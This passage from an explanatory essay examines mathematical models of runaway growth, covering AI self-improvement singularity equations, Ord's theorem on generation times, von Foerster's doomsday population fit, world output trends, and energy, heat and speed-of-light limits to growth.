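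*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes people designing AI until it matches them, after which AI takes over. The designers' intelligence stays constant during the first period, so data from that period can't show how progress depends on intelligence, and any observed growth rate is compatible with any later rule. In Kendiukhov's worked example, AI starts at a hundredth of the human level and doubles every 18 months. It catches up after ten years, and if growth then follows A², where A is the AI's level, it reaches infinity 2.2 years later. If the power is 1.1 instead and the growth rate doesn't jump at the handover, it reaches infinity about 22 years later. If growth follows A log A, it never does. The data from the first ten years would be identical in all three cases.

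Kendiukhov suggests that a gradual handover could reveal the later rule early, because AI systems may help with research well before they match people at everything. People could then measure it, but only over the range of capability they had already seen.

### Solomonoff's model

In the speed explosion, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so n doublings take 4 − 4/2ⁿ years in total. After ten doublings, speed has increased about a thousandfold and about a day and a half remains before year 4. Infinitely many more doublings would have to happen in that time.

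This is a simplified version of what Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, proposed. His own model includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, at the point when machines can match human researchers. Spending at a rate R adds new machine researchers:

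dc/dt = Rx.

The community in turn makes computing cheaper. With the original community, x doubles every four years, and with twice as many researchers it doubles every two. Combining the two relations removes x and leaves

dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R.

The c² term produces a singularity for any positive R. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole original community (R = 1), Solomonoff calculates that growth reaches infinity in 4.62 years. A tenth of that spending gives 11.11 years, and a hundredth gives 21.51. Solving the equation exactly shortens these times by about a tenth of a year. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only about 17 years because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

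Solomonoff didn't believe growth would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down as the infinity approaches, and that the weak assumption here was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Over the 11 years of his middle case, he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold. His equations imply that this would require computing power per dollar to rise nearly 9,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, which would take half a century at the old pace. He thought technologies already in sight could provide several more orders of magnitude, roughly what his forecast required.

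Under the same equation, the community takes almost all of the 11 years to grow a hundredfold, and then only six more weeks to reach infinity. A community of any size would find it hard to design, build and install one new generation of computers in six weeks, let alone infinitely many.

### Ord's theorem about rounds of improvement

Differential equations leave out this difficulty because in them every improvement feeds back at once. Ord includes it by having AI systems improve in rounds. In each round, human or artificial researchers design and build a better system, then use it to design the next. Similarly, when a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone.

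Suppose first that every round takes a year and adds f(A) to the current level, A. After any finite number of years, there have been finitely many rounds, each adding a finite amount, so A is still finite however fast f grows. The table compares dA/dt = 0.1A², which reaches infinity at year 10, with a process that adds 0.1A² once a year.

| Year | Continuous feedback | One round a year |
|---|---|---|
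| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 12 | no meaning | 20 |
| 14 | no meaning | 398 |
| 16 | no meaning | 26 million |
| 18 | no meaning | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The yearly rounds remove the singularity but not the explosion. They postpone it by a few years.

Rounds may also get shorter, since faster AI systems could build their successors sooner. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the successive generation times, and let each round add some gain to A. His theorem, published in August 2026, is that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if two things are true:

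1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the second the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds its starting level plus that total. The two conditions together are also sufficient. Let t∞ be the total of the generation times. Because the gains add up to infinity, for any finite level, some round takes A past it. Every round finishes before t∞, so A passes every finite level before t∞.

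It follows that no process with a minimum generation time can have a singularity. If every generation takes at least a day, at most 365 fit into an ordinary year. Generation times that shrink towards zero don't guarantee a singularity either. For example, times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... years add up to infinity, as the doubling times did for A log A.

Ord gives two examples to show how little the size of the gains matters. In the first, the nth generation takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. These times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth generation takes time 1/n^1.01, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. This process does have a singularity, because its generation times have a finite total and its gains still add up to infinity.

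If both processes start at A = 1, with time in years, the first goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10⁶²⁰ within 25 months, while the second reaches about 3. The second reaches infinity shortly after year 100, but by year 63, after some 10⁴³ rounds, it has gained less than 100, and its rounds last about 10⁻³⁶ seconds. The first process, which has no singularity, stays far ahead until the last instant before the second reaches infinity. Ord's theorem determines which process reaches infinity by a fixed date, but that is a poor guide to which one would change the world.

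The theorem also shows that a falling doubling time is a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of a singularity. In the table, A grows 2.6 million-fold between years 16 and 17, which is 21 doublings in one round, or one every 17 days on average. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, although every round still takes a year.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink all the way to zero. Some feedback loops in AI research take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Others take months, such as improving the main training run of a new model. The fastest, such as an AI system rewriting the software that surrounds it, take seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. Some minimum must exist,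 because each round involves at least one computation and no computation is instantaneous. How long that minimum is remains unknown, and is a much more useful question than whether it is zero.

### When a measure reaches infinity and nothing else does

A quantity can reach infinity without anything infinite happening in the world, depending on how people measure it. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of work, and developers cut that chance by one percentage point a year. The mean time between failures is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours in year 5, 100 hours in year 9 and infinite in year 10. This is the same hyperbolic curve, but in year 10 reliability rises only from 99% to 100%.

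Ord borrows a distinction from physics between infinities that a change of coordinates can remove and those it can't. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at its outer edge, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains in any coordinates. An infinite mean time between failures is of the same kind as the one at the edge. So, roughly, would be an infinite "time horizon", a measure from the research organisation METR based on how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of computer work, but the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve far harder problems.

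If A grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so either both have a singularity on the same date or neither has one. The choice between a score and its logarithm decided whether progress in chess looked linear or exponential earlier, but it doesn't affect whether there is a singularity. It does matter whether a measure that goes to infinity corresponds to something that stops at a finite level.

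Some physical measures can grow to infinity without causing a problem, so the common objection that nothing physical can do so is too broad. But a singularity in such a measure doesn't support the idea of unlimited intelligence. Ord also doubts that such measures would shorten generation times, since they describe how long a system can work, not how fast.

### Adding limits on power, data and money

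Another way to make the equations realistic is to put the limits in explicitly. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, do this for the electricity, data and capital that AI development uses. They cap the rate at which a data centre can process information by its tightest constraint. That may be the power supply, the speed at which data can move in and out, or the speed of its memory. The growth of capability then obeys

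dA/dt ≤ Φ(A) × φ

where φ is the capped rate of processing and Φ(A) describes how much a system of capability A gains from each unit of processing.

A cap on φ rules out a singularity only if Φ grows no faster than roughly in proportion to A. If Φ(A) = A², a data centre with constant power still follows dA/dt = φA², which reaches infinity in finite time because each unit of processing yields ever larger gains as the system gets cleverer, without limit. Infinite growth therefore doesn't require increasing power, and excluding it requires a limit on what a fixed amount of computing can achieve.

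The framework adds the sources of feedback into a total power, which serves as r. Algorithms contribute one share, and computing, data and energy contribute others, depending on how fast each grows as capital grows. A total that stays above 1 can lead to a singularity. A resource that has reached its cap contributes nothing, so caps lower the total, but they don't change algorithms' share.

Capital pays for the other inputs to growth. Jafari and colleagues argue that borrowing limits and rising prices for chips and power keep capital from growing faster than exponentially in the long run. Exponential growth in capital isn't enough to produce a singularity when the feedback from capability is linear. They also study a case in which capital itself reaches infinity by a fixed date, and conclude that linear feedback still wouldn't produce a singularity, which seems mistaken. If dA/dt = a(t)A,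 the logarithm of A rises by the integral of a(t), and by their own formula that integral becomes infinite by that date, so A must become infinite too.

Their preferred measure of capability rises as an AI system's errors on a set of tests fall towards fixed minimum levels, which they call irreducible. If errors really can't fall below those levels, the measure has a maximum and could never reach infinity, however strong the feedback is. The condition for a singularity would then apply only to some other measure.

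Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate the total power from records of computing, electricity use and test results, and to use the estimate to warn of a singularity or rule one out. But the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level of A up to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels reached so far. Ord therefore treats a measured power above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity and one below 1 as limited evidence against. For example, if monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, a power law fitted to those months would have a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

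### Where the equation stops applying

Some economists have rejected certain growth equations because they reach infinity in finite time. Sandberg quotes growth theorists who say a plausible law of knowledge growth must not predict infinite knowledge at some future date or zero knowledge at some past date. Among power laws, only r = 1 meets both requirements, so they conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg replies that a simplified model need not hold for all time. An equation can describe several decades well even if it fails outside them, and rejecting it for that failure would discard an accurate description of those decades.

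A model of city growth that Sandberg reviews illustrates how the failure might happen. In the model, a city spends its resources on upkeep and expansion. If doubling the city's size more than doubles its output, the equation leads to a singularity. The model's creators think the city would run short of resources first and then shrink, unless an innovation raised the limit and let growth resume. Each new innovation would have to arrive sooner than the last. Reaching infinity would require the intervals between innovations to shrink to zero, which Ord's theorem rules out if every innovation takes at least some minimum time.

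In the example with a singularity at year 10, suppose that each round of improvement takes at least a month and at most doubles A. The hyperbolic curve first doubles within a month when A reaches 60, two months before the singularity. After that, the curve doubles faster than the process can. If A then doubled every month, it would reach 60 million about a year and a half after the date when the equation predicts infinity. Someone relying on the equation would have been nearly right to expect an upheaval around year 10, but wrong to expect infinite capability.

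This example sets no ceiling, however. Monthly doubling would eventually pass any limit if it never stopped, and so would the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred. A has a ceiling only if its gains add up to a finite total or its growth stops at some level. A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee either condition, nor does replacing A² with A log A. Whether there is a ceiling, and how high it is, depends on facts about resources, computing and research that the equation doesn't contain.

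## Population and output as a test of runaway growth

World population is the one long record in which a finite-time singularity seemed to be under way. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to two thousand years of estimates and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

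### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois argued against using the logistic curve for human populations. Biologists had fitted that curve to fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, where crowding slows growth. The three suggested that people are different because they communicate, so they can form coalitions against nature instead of competing with one another. A larger human population might therefore grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one.

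They therefore made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to be found from the data. This gives dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k), which has a finite-time singularity for any positive k, because the power is above 1. Their 24 estimates ran from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was 7%. The power of N comes out at about 2.01, almost exactly the plain hyperbola, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the singularity. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

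The precise day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in an interview with Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The fit gave the date only to within five and a half years. The authors also ran the formula backwards and happily pointed out the absurd result, which was a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's estimate of when the universe began.

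The formula did well for longer than one might expect:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The formula's population estimate for 2000 was about 12% too high. In 1945, the demographer Frank Notestein had forecast 3.3 billion for 2000, almost 50% too low. The formula fails for later years, even allowing for its error margin. If the singularity is moved to 2032, the latest date the margin allows, the curve still gives about 33 billion people today.

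Writers disagree about when the formula failed. The blogger Scott Alexander says in *1960* (2019) that population left the curve in 1961. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that accuracy began to falter around 1993. Most of the disagreement disappears once growth rates are separated from population totals. Our World in Data (2025) puts the peak in population growth at 2.3% a year, in 1963. The formula required only about 1.6% that year. In the 1970s actual growth averaged slightly less than the formula required, and in the 1980s it averaged 1.8% against 2.4%. But population had risen above the curve by then. It was still above it in 1994, as Willms observed in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, and fell below it soon afterwards.

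So the growth rate had been falling for about thirty years before the total dropped below the curve. Anyone who checked only the total during those years would have concluded that runaway growth was on schedule. Umpleby lists one such check, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", published in *Science* in 1987. By 2025 the growth rate was 0.84% (Statistics Times, 2025), while the formula required about 70%.

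### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues explained the feedback only loosely. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a two-part economic mechanism for it.

The first part comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so adding people to it lowers output per person. If incomes are above some basic level, the population grows until incomes fall back to that level. Better technology lets more people live at that income, so population rises in step with technology. The second part is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more to make when more people use it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, which Kremer takes to mean that technology improves at twice the percentage rate.

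Together these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself. This gives the hyperbolic equation again, dp/dt = cp², where p is the population and c is a constant. If ideas are less productive, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, Kremer finds that the growth rate is proportional to roughly p^(2/3). The power in the equation drops from 2 to about 5/3, which is still above 1, so the singularity remains.

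Besides fitting a curve, Kremer compared regions that had been isolated from each other. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. Larger regions initially had larger populations. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by initial population, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, where the people had died out. This fits the mechanism well, but there are only five cases, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

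The feedback loop between population and technology broke when higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children. In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts instantly to better technology. In the fuller version, it takes time to adjust, so technology can get ahead of population and incomes rise. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, so population growth declines even though technology keeps improving.

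To stop the growth, von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one proposal. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. A few governments, most notably China's, limited births by force, but fertility also fell in countries that never tried to do so.

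Demographers now argue about when the population will peak. The UN (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. A paper by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author, summarised by Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026), puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056 and estimates that women now have about 2.2 children or fewer on average. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) refits the hyperbola and proposes that the population will peak in 2030 rather than reach the curve's singularity. That is hard to believe, because about 134 million people are born each year and 58 million die (Our World in Data), so births would have to fall by more than half within four years unless deaths rose sharply.

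### World output

Economic output could in principle have kept accelerating without population doing so. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tested both in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), using two thousand years of population estimates, the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, and long series of stock prices. They fitted power laws that reach infinity at a critical date, some with oscillations that quicken as the date approaches. The fits for population and output both gave a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years.

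They took the date to mark an abrupt change to some new regime, not a literal infinity. They thought the change had already begun because, in their data, population growth had peaked around 1970, about eighty years before the singularity date. Eighty years is 4% of the period they studied.

In 2020 the economist David Roodman published *Modeling the Human Trajectory* for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Earlier fits had treated departures from a fixed growth path as errors, but Roodman built randomness into the growth process, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures, with a median date of 2047 for infinite output.

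Roodman also used the model to predict growth in each period from the data before it. Growth was faster than predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower than predicted in recent decades. He rejected infinite output as impossible, but took the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last century's steady growth suggests. In a version of the model that included natural resources, output could explode and then collapse as the resources ran down.

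A plain hyperbola with its singularity in 2047 would grow by about 5% a year in 2026. UN DESA's *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) projects growth of 2.5% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027. Alexander, drawing on conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that the doubling time of world output shrank for most of history and stopped shrinking around 1960. He attributes this to the end of accelerating population growth, since fewer additional people meant fewer additional inventors.

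### How much of the record is guesswork

Nobody counted the world's population or measured its output in 3000 BC. Estimates of ancient output are usually a guess at population multiplied by a guess at income per person, so they provide little evidence beyond the population figures. According to a note on DeLong's estimates, available from Equitable Growth, agreement between different population series shows only that they are roughly the same, not that they are correct.

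Kremer's population table doesn't support the claim, often made for the hyperbola, that people in almost any century could have used it to find the right date. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Elizabeth I to within 110. Alexander says that even an ancient Egyptian economist would have arrived at the early twenty-first century. But a hyperbola through Kremer's figures for 3000 BC and 1000 BC reaches infinity in about 220 BC. One through AD 1 and 800 reaches it around AD 3500, and one through AD 1 and 1600 around AD 2325. Two-point fits are crude, but their dates shouldn't differ by thousands of years if the trend had pointed to the same date for millennia.

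The growth rates in the same table are just as uneven. Between 5000 BC and the year 1, population rose 34-fold, but its growth rate rose only from 0.034% to 0.056% a year. Under Kremer's simple model, the growth rate would also have risen 34-fold. Yakovenko finds in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* that population at first grew exponentially, then somewhat faster, and followed a hyperbola only from about 1700. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data on output are too poor to tell one smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and of industry.

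If a single feedback loop drove growth for twelve thousand years, we would expect growth to accelerate again once the loop is repaired. If growth came from a few jumps with different causes, another may or may not come, and the earlier ones can't be used to predict its date. A fitted date can also match later events by luck. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) cites a singularity in income per person that researchers had estimated for 2005. The paper treats that date's closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence.

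### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015 and published in 2021), the economist and 2018 Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like on the way to a singularity, rather than extrapolating output. He used "singularity" to mean a steep and lasting acceleration in growth driven by computing.

In his model everything turns on how easily computers and other capital can replace labour. If they replace it easily, cheaper computing leads firms to use much more of it, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth speeds up. If they don't, the work that computers can't do holds everything else back. There is a similar question about consumers, who might spend more of their budgets on information goods as these get cheaper, or might buy all they want and spend the savings on haircuts and nursing care. Nordhaus looked for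 the following signs, mainly in data for the United States:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Did Nordhaus find it? |
|---|---|
| Consumers shift their spending strongly towards information goods | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Yes, slowly |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Computers, software and similar goods make up a rising share of capital | Yes |

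Even the trends that pointed toward a singularity were so slow that he estimated it was about a century or more away.

Nordhaus's data predate current AI systems, so his tests need to be run again. The UN's growth figures for 2026 show no acceleration in world output so far, although the UN says AI-driven trade and investment are partly supporting growth in some countries. A negative result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because growth can stay close to its old trend until the last few years before a singularity, as in Moravec's equation. Revisions to productivity statistics could hide a gap that small. Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way in the 2010s, but they can't rule one out for the 2030s.

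### Two readings of the record

Runaway population growth slowed instead of continuing towards infinity, which supports the bounded-growth view in one important respect. When growth was fastest, the world's population was on course to double every thirty years. If it peaks at 9 or 10 billion, it will have roughly tripled since the growth rate began to fall.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argue that any process heading for a finite-time singularity must change before that date, because its hyperbolic path can't continue past it. In six long information technology trends, covering storage, bandwidth and computing speed, they rejected a constant exponential rate in favour of faster growth, and a hyperbola usually fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential. By their argument, these trends must also break. Population growth broke from its hyperbolic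 path more than sixty years before the fitted date, which suggests that the break in these trends may also come early.

Von Foerster's law did not predict the slowdown in population growth. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the law as an approximation to a more general growth equation, and notes that the approximation fails near the singularity. But the general equation gives faster growth than the approximation, so population would reach infinity sooner. Growth slowed because people came to want fewer children, a change that neither equation includes.

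Population growth also slowed without reaching a physical limit. Von Foerster and colleagues predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." In fact, food supplies grew faster than population, and there was still plenty of room when growth slowed. The record therefore shows that a feedback loop can break, but it provides very little evidence about how many people the Earth could support or how high a ceiling on technology might be.

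On the other reading, the notable fact is how long growth accelerated before it slowed. By Kremer's figures, the population growth rate rose more than 400-fold between 10,000 BC and the 1960s. Even if that rise came in jumps, someone who expected growth to level off would have been wrong for most of recorded history. In 1700 or 1900, a general belief that growth must eventually slow would have been correct but almost useless.

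The loop might also return if AI systems can do research. Alexander points out that the old economy turned wealth into more people and so into more inventors, while the industrial economy turned it into machines, and "tractors can't invent things". With AI, money could buy more researchers directly, without waiting twenty years for them to grow up or depending on how many children people want. Whether growth would accelerate again depends on how productive the extra research is, and on how many chips and how much electricity are available to run the AI systems.

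## Limits set by energy, heat, materials and the speed of light

If AI systems did the research and robots did the building, the economy could grow without more people, but it would still need energy. Energy use can't grow by a fixed percentage forever, and hardly anyone disputes that. The economist Noah Smith calls the argument correct in a reply on the blog Noahpinion to a physicist who had made it. People disagree about how far away the limits are, and about whether a limit on energy also limits the economy. Malani's *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) describes a long debate, often between natural scientists and economists. One side holds that finite resources constrain growth, and the other that productivity and substitution can relax the constraint.

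### Why using energy warms the planet

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car warms the air through its engine, brakes and tyres, and a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. Because empty space surrounds Earth, the planet can shed heat only by radiating it. The rate at which it radiates heat rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero).

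Sunlight supplies nearly all the heat that Earth radiates today. Suppose people add heat equal to a fraction q of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth then warms from its present temperature T₀ to a temperature T at which it radiates 1 + q times as much:

(T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + q.

People use about 633 exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) of energy a year, about 1/6,000 of the 3.8 million EJ of sunlight that Earth absorbs. The resulting waste heat is enough to warm the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts for the greenhouse gases that people have added. Waste heat would become a serious problem only if energy use grew several hundredfold.

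### From a limit to a date

If energy use starts at D₀ and grows at a continuous rate r, it is D₀e^(rt) after t years. It reaches a limit L when e^(rt) = L/D₀. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

t = k/r, where k = ln(L/D₀).

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates k, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a limit to starting energy use, which it takes as 633 EJ a year. A limit ten times higher adds only 2.3 to k. The value is about 10 for enough heat to bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, 9 for all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and 31 for the Sun's whole output. If energy use grew by 1% a year, the surface would reach boiling point in about 1,000 years. At 15%, roughly the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, it would take 67 years.

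The boiling figure starts from the wrong temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith's equations imply that the Earth is now at 255 kelvins (−18 °C), which is how cold it would be without a greenhouse effect. The real average at the surface is about 288 kelvins (15 °C), so less warming is needed to boil water. Correcting this halves the limit, from about 22,000 times today's energy use to about 11,000 times. But halving the limit lowers k by only 0.7, from 10.0 to 9.3, and shortens the time to reach the limit from 1,000 years to 930 in one case and from 67 years to 62 in the other.

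The table uses the corrected temperature and adds two lower thresholds from Balbi and Lingam. The middle growth rate, 2.3%, multiplies energy use by ten each century.

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | k | Years at 1% | Years at 2.3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth warms by 6 °C | 520 | 6.3 | 630 | 270 | 42 |
| Surface reaches 57 °C | 4,400 | 8.4 | 840 | 360 | 56 |
| Use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600 | 9.1 | 910 | 390 | 60 |
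| Surface reaches 100 °C | 11,000 | 9.3 | 930 | 400 | 62 |
| Use equals the Sun's whole output | 2 × 10¹³ | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,330 | 204 |

Warming would threaten life long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam use a threshold of 6 degrees, taken from ecological models in which rapid warming of that size is enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. At around 57 °C, a planet may enter a "moist greenhouse" state and lose much of its water. Balbi and Lingam find that a planet whose energy use grows by 1% a year becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which they place around 1800 for humanity.

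The physicist Thomas Murphy reached similar dates in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). He calculated that if energy use kept growing at 2.3% a year, close to the average over the past century, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years and people would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,300. He meant this to show that the extrapolation is absurd, and thought it implausible that the economy would ever grow large enough for waste heat to matter. He expected energy use to peak much earlier, possibly within decades, because cheap fossil fuels had driven most of its growth and would not last.

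Fuel for nuclear fusion could last much longer, but exponential growth in demand would drastically shorten that time. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that seawater's deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could yield 15.8 trillion EJ, more than twenty million times as much as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. It would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only about 1,900 years if use grew by 1% a year and about 150 years if it grew by 15%. At either growth rate, Earth would become too hot well before the fuel ran out.

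### Ways around the heat limit

Solar power avoids some of the warming, because Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. A panel adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight, so Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black, perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 units of heat for each unit of energy it supplies. With such panels, the 6-degree threshold rises from 520 times today's energy use to about 1,700 times, which 1% growth would reach 120 years later.

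Real panels have less of an advantage. If a black panel turns a quarter of the light into electricity and covers ground that reflected 30% of it, then for each unit of sunlight it adds 0.3 units of heat and produces 0.25 units of electricity. That is slightly more heat than the same electricity would release if it came from a source that wasn't already part of Earth's heat balance. Panels over the sea or dark forest, which reflect little light, would add much less heat. Solar power is also limited by the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 8,600 times today's energy use. If perfect black panels captured all of it, the planet would warm by about 27 degrees.

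People could also shade the planet, with particles in the upper atmosphere or screens in space, so that they could release more waste heat without warming it. Even if they blocked all sunlight and got their energy from fusion, Earth could radiate only about 6,000 times today's energy use at its present temperature.

Greater efficiency also helps, because a tenfold improvement allows ten times as much useful work for the same heat. That is enough for 230 years of growth at 1% a year, or 15 years at 15%. AI's energy efficiency has so far improved much faster than either rate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold every year recently. But people keep finding uses that need more energy, and generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands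 of times as much as a simple text answer. Computers can still become much more efficient, but many other machines have little room left to improve. Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80–90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light.

If industry moved off Earth, its heat would no longer warm the planet. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and a swarm of collectors orbiting the Sun could in principle capture the rest. This would raise the energy limit about two-billion-fold, the largest gain from any of these options. Growth at 1% a year would reach the new limit about 2,100 years later than the old one, and growth at 15% about 140 years later. Each machine in space would still have to shed its own heat and, like Earth, could do so only by radiation. A surface at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts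 per square metre, so an orbiting data centre that used a gigawatt would need more than two square kilometres of radiating surface.

Some companies are already planning to put data centres in orbit. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of them, and that it cited in its application a future civilisation that uses its star's whole energy output. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rival rocket company, so he is not neutral on the case for space.) Balbi and Lingam list three possible futures for a growing civilisation: it expands into space, stops growing, or destroys itself.

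### The speed of light

Beyond the Sun, growth depends on reaching other stars. Suppose collectors leave Earth today in every direction at the speed of light, c. After t years they have reached everything within a distance ct, which is a sphere of volume

V = (4/3)πc³t³.

Within t years, a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light, c, can reach a volume of V = (4/3)π(ct)³. This volume grows by 4πc³t² per year, which is a fraction 3/t of V. The growth rate is therefore 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000 years, when the next doubling takes about 2,600 years.

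If stars are evenly spread, the energy within reach grows at the same falling rate, so energy use that grows by a fixed percentage each year must eventually exceed it. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this happens for a civilisation that expands only as fast as its demand requires. At 1% growth, its frontier would have to move faster than light once it was 300 light years away, after about 4,400 years. At 15%, the limit comes at 20 light years, after about 240 years. Sending out collectors at light speed from today would not delay the limit by much, to about 5,200 years at 1% growth and 290 years at 15%.

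The real limit is probably tighter, because the Milky Way is a thin disc. Once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within reach grows more like t² than t³, and the growth rate falls to about 2/t.

The speed of light rules out both endless exponential growth and a finite-time singularity in energy use, but it still allows energy use to grow without limit as long as there are always more stars to reach. Energy use would have a ceiling only if the supply of matter and energy were finite.

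### *The Limits to Growth*

Shortages and pollution might end growth long before heat does. The best-known attempt to model this is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. They used a computer model called World3 to simulate how population, food production, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect each other.

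In the World3 model, factories produce more factories, so industry can grow exponentially, but it also uses up resources. As the best deposits run out, society has to put more of its machinery into mining and drilling, which leaves less to replace worn-out factories. Pollution also builds up and, after a delay, harms food production and health. By the time the damage is obvious, more is on the way, and population and industry have already passed the level the planet can support. They then decline, often steeply. This pattern, called overshoot, doesn't occur in logistic growth.

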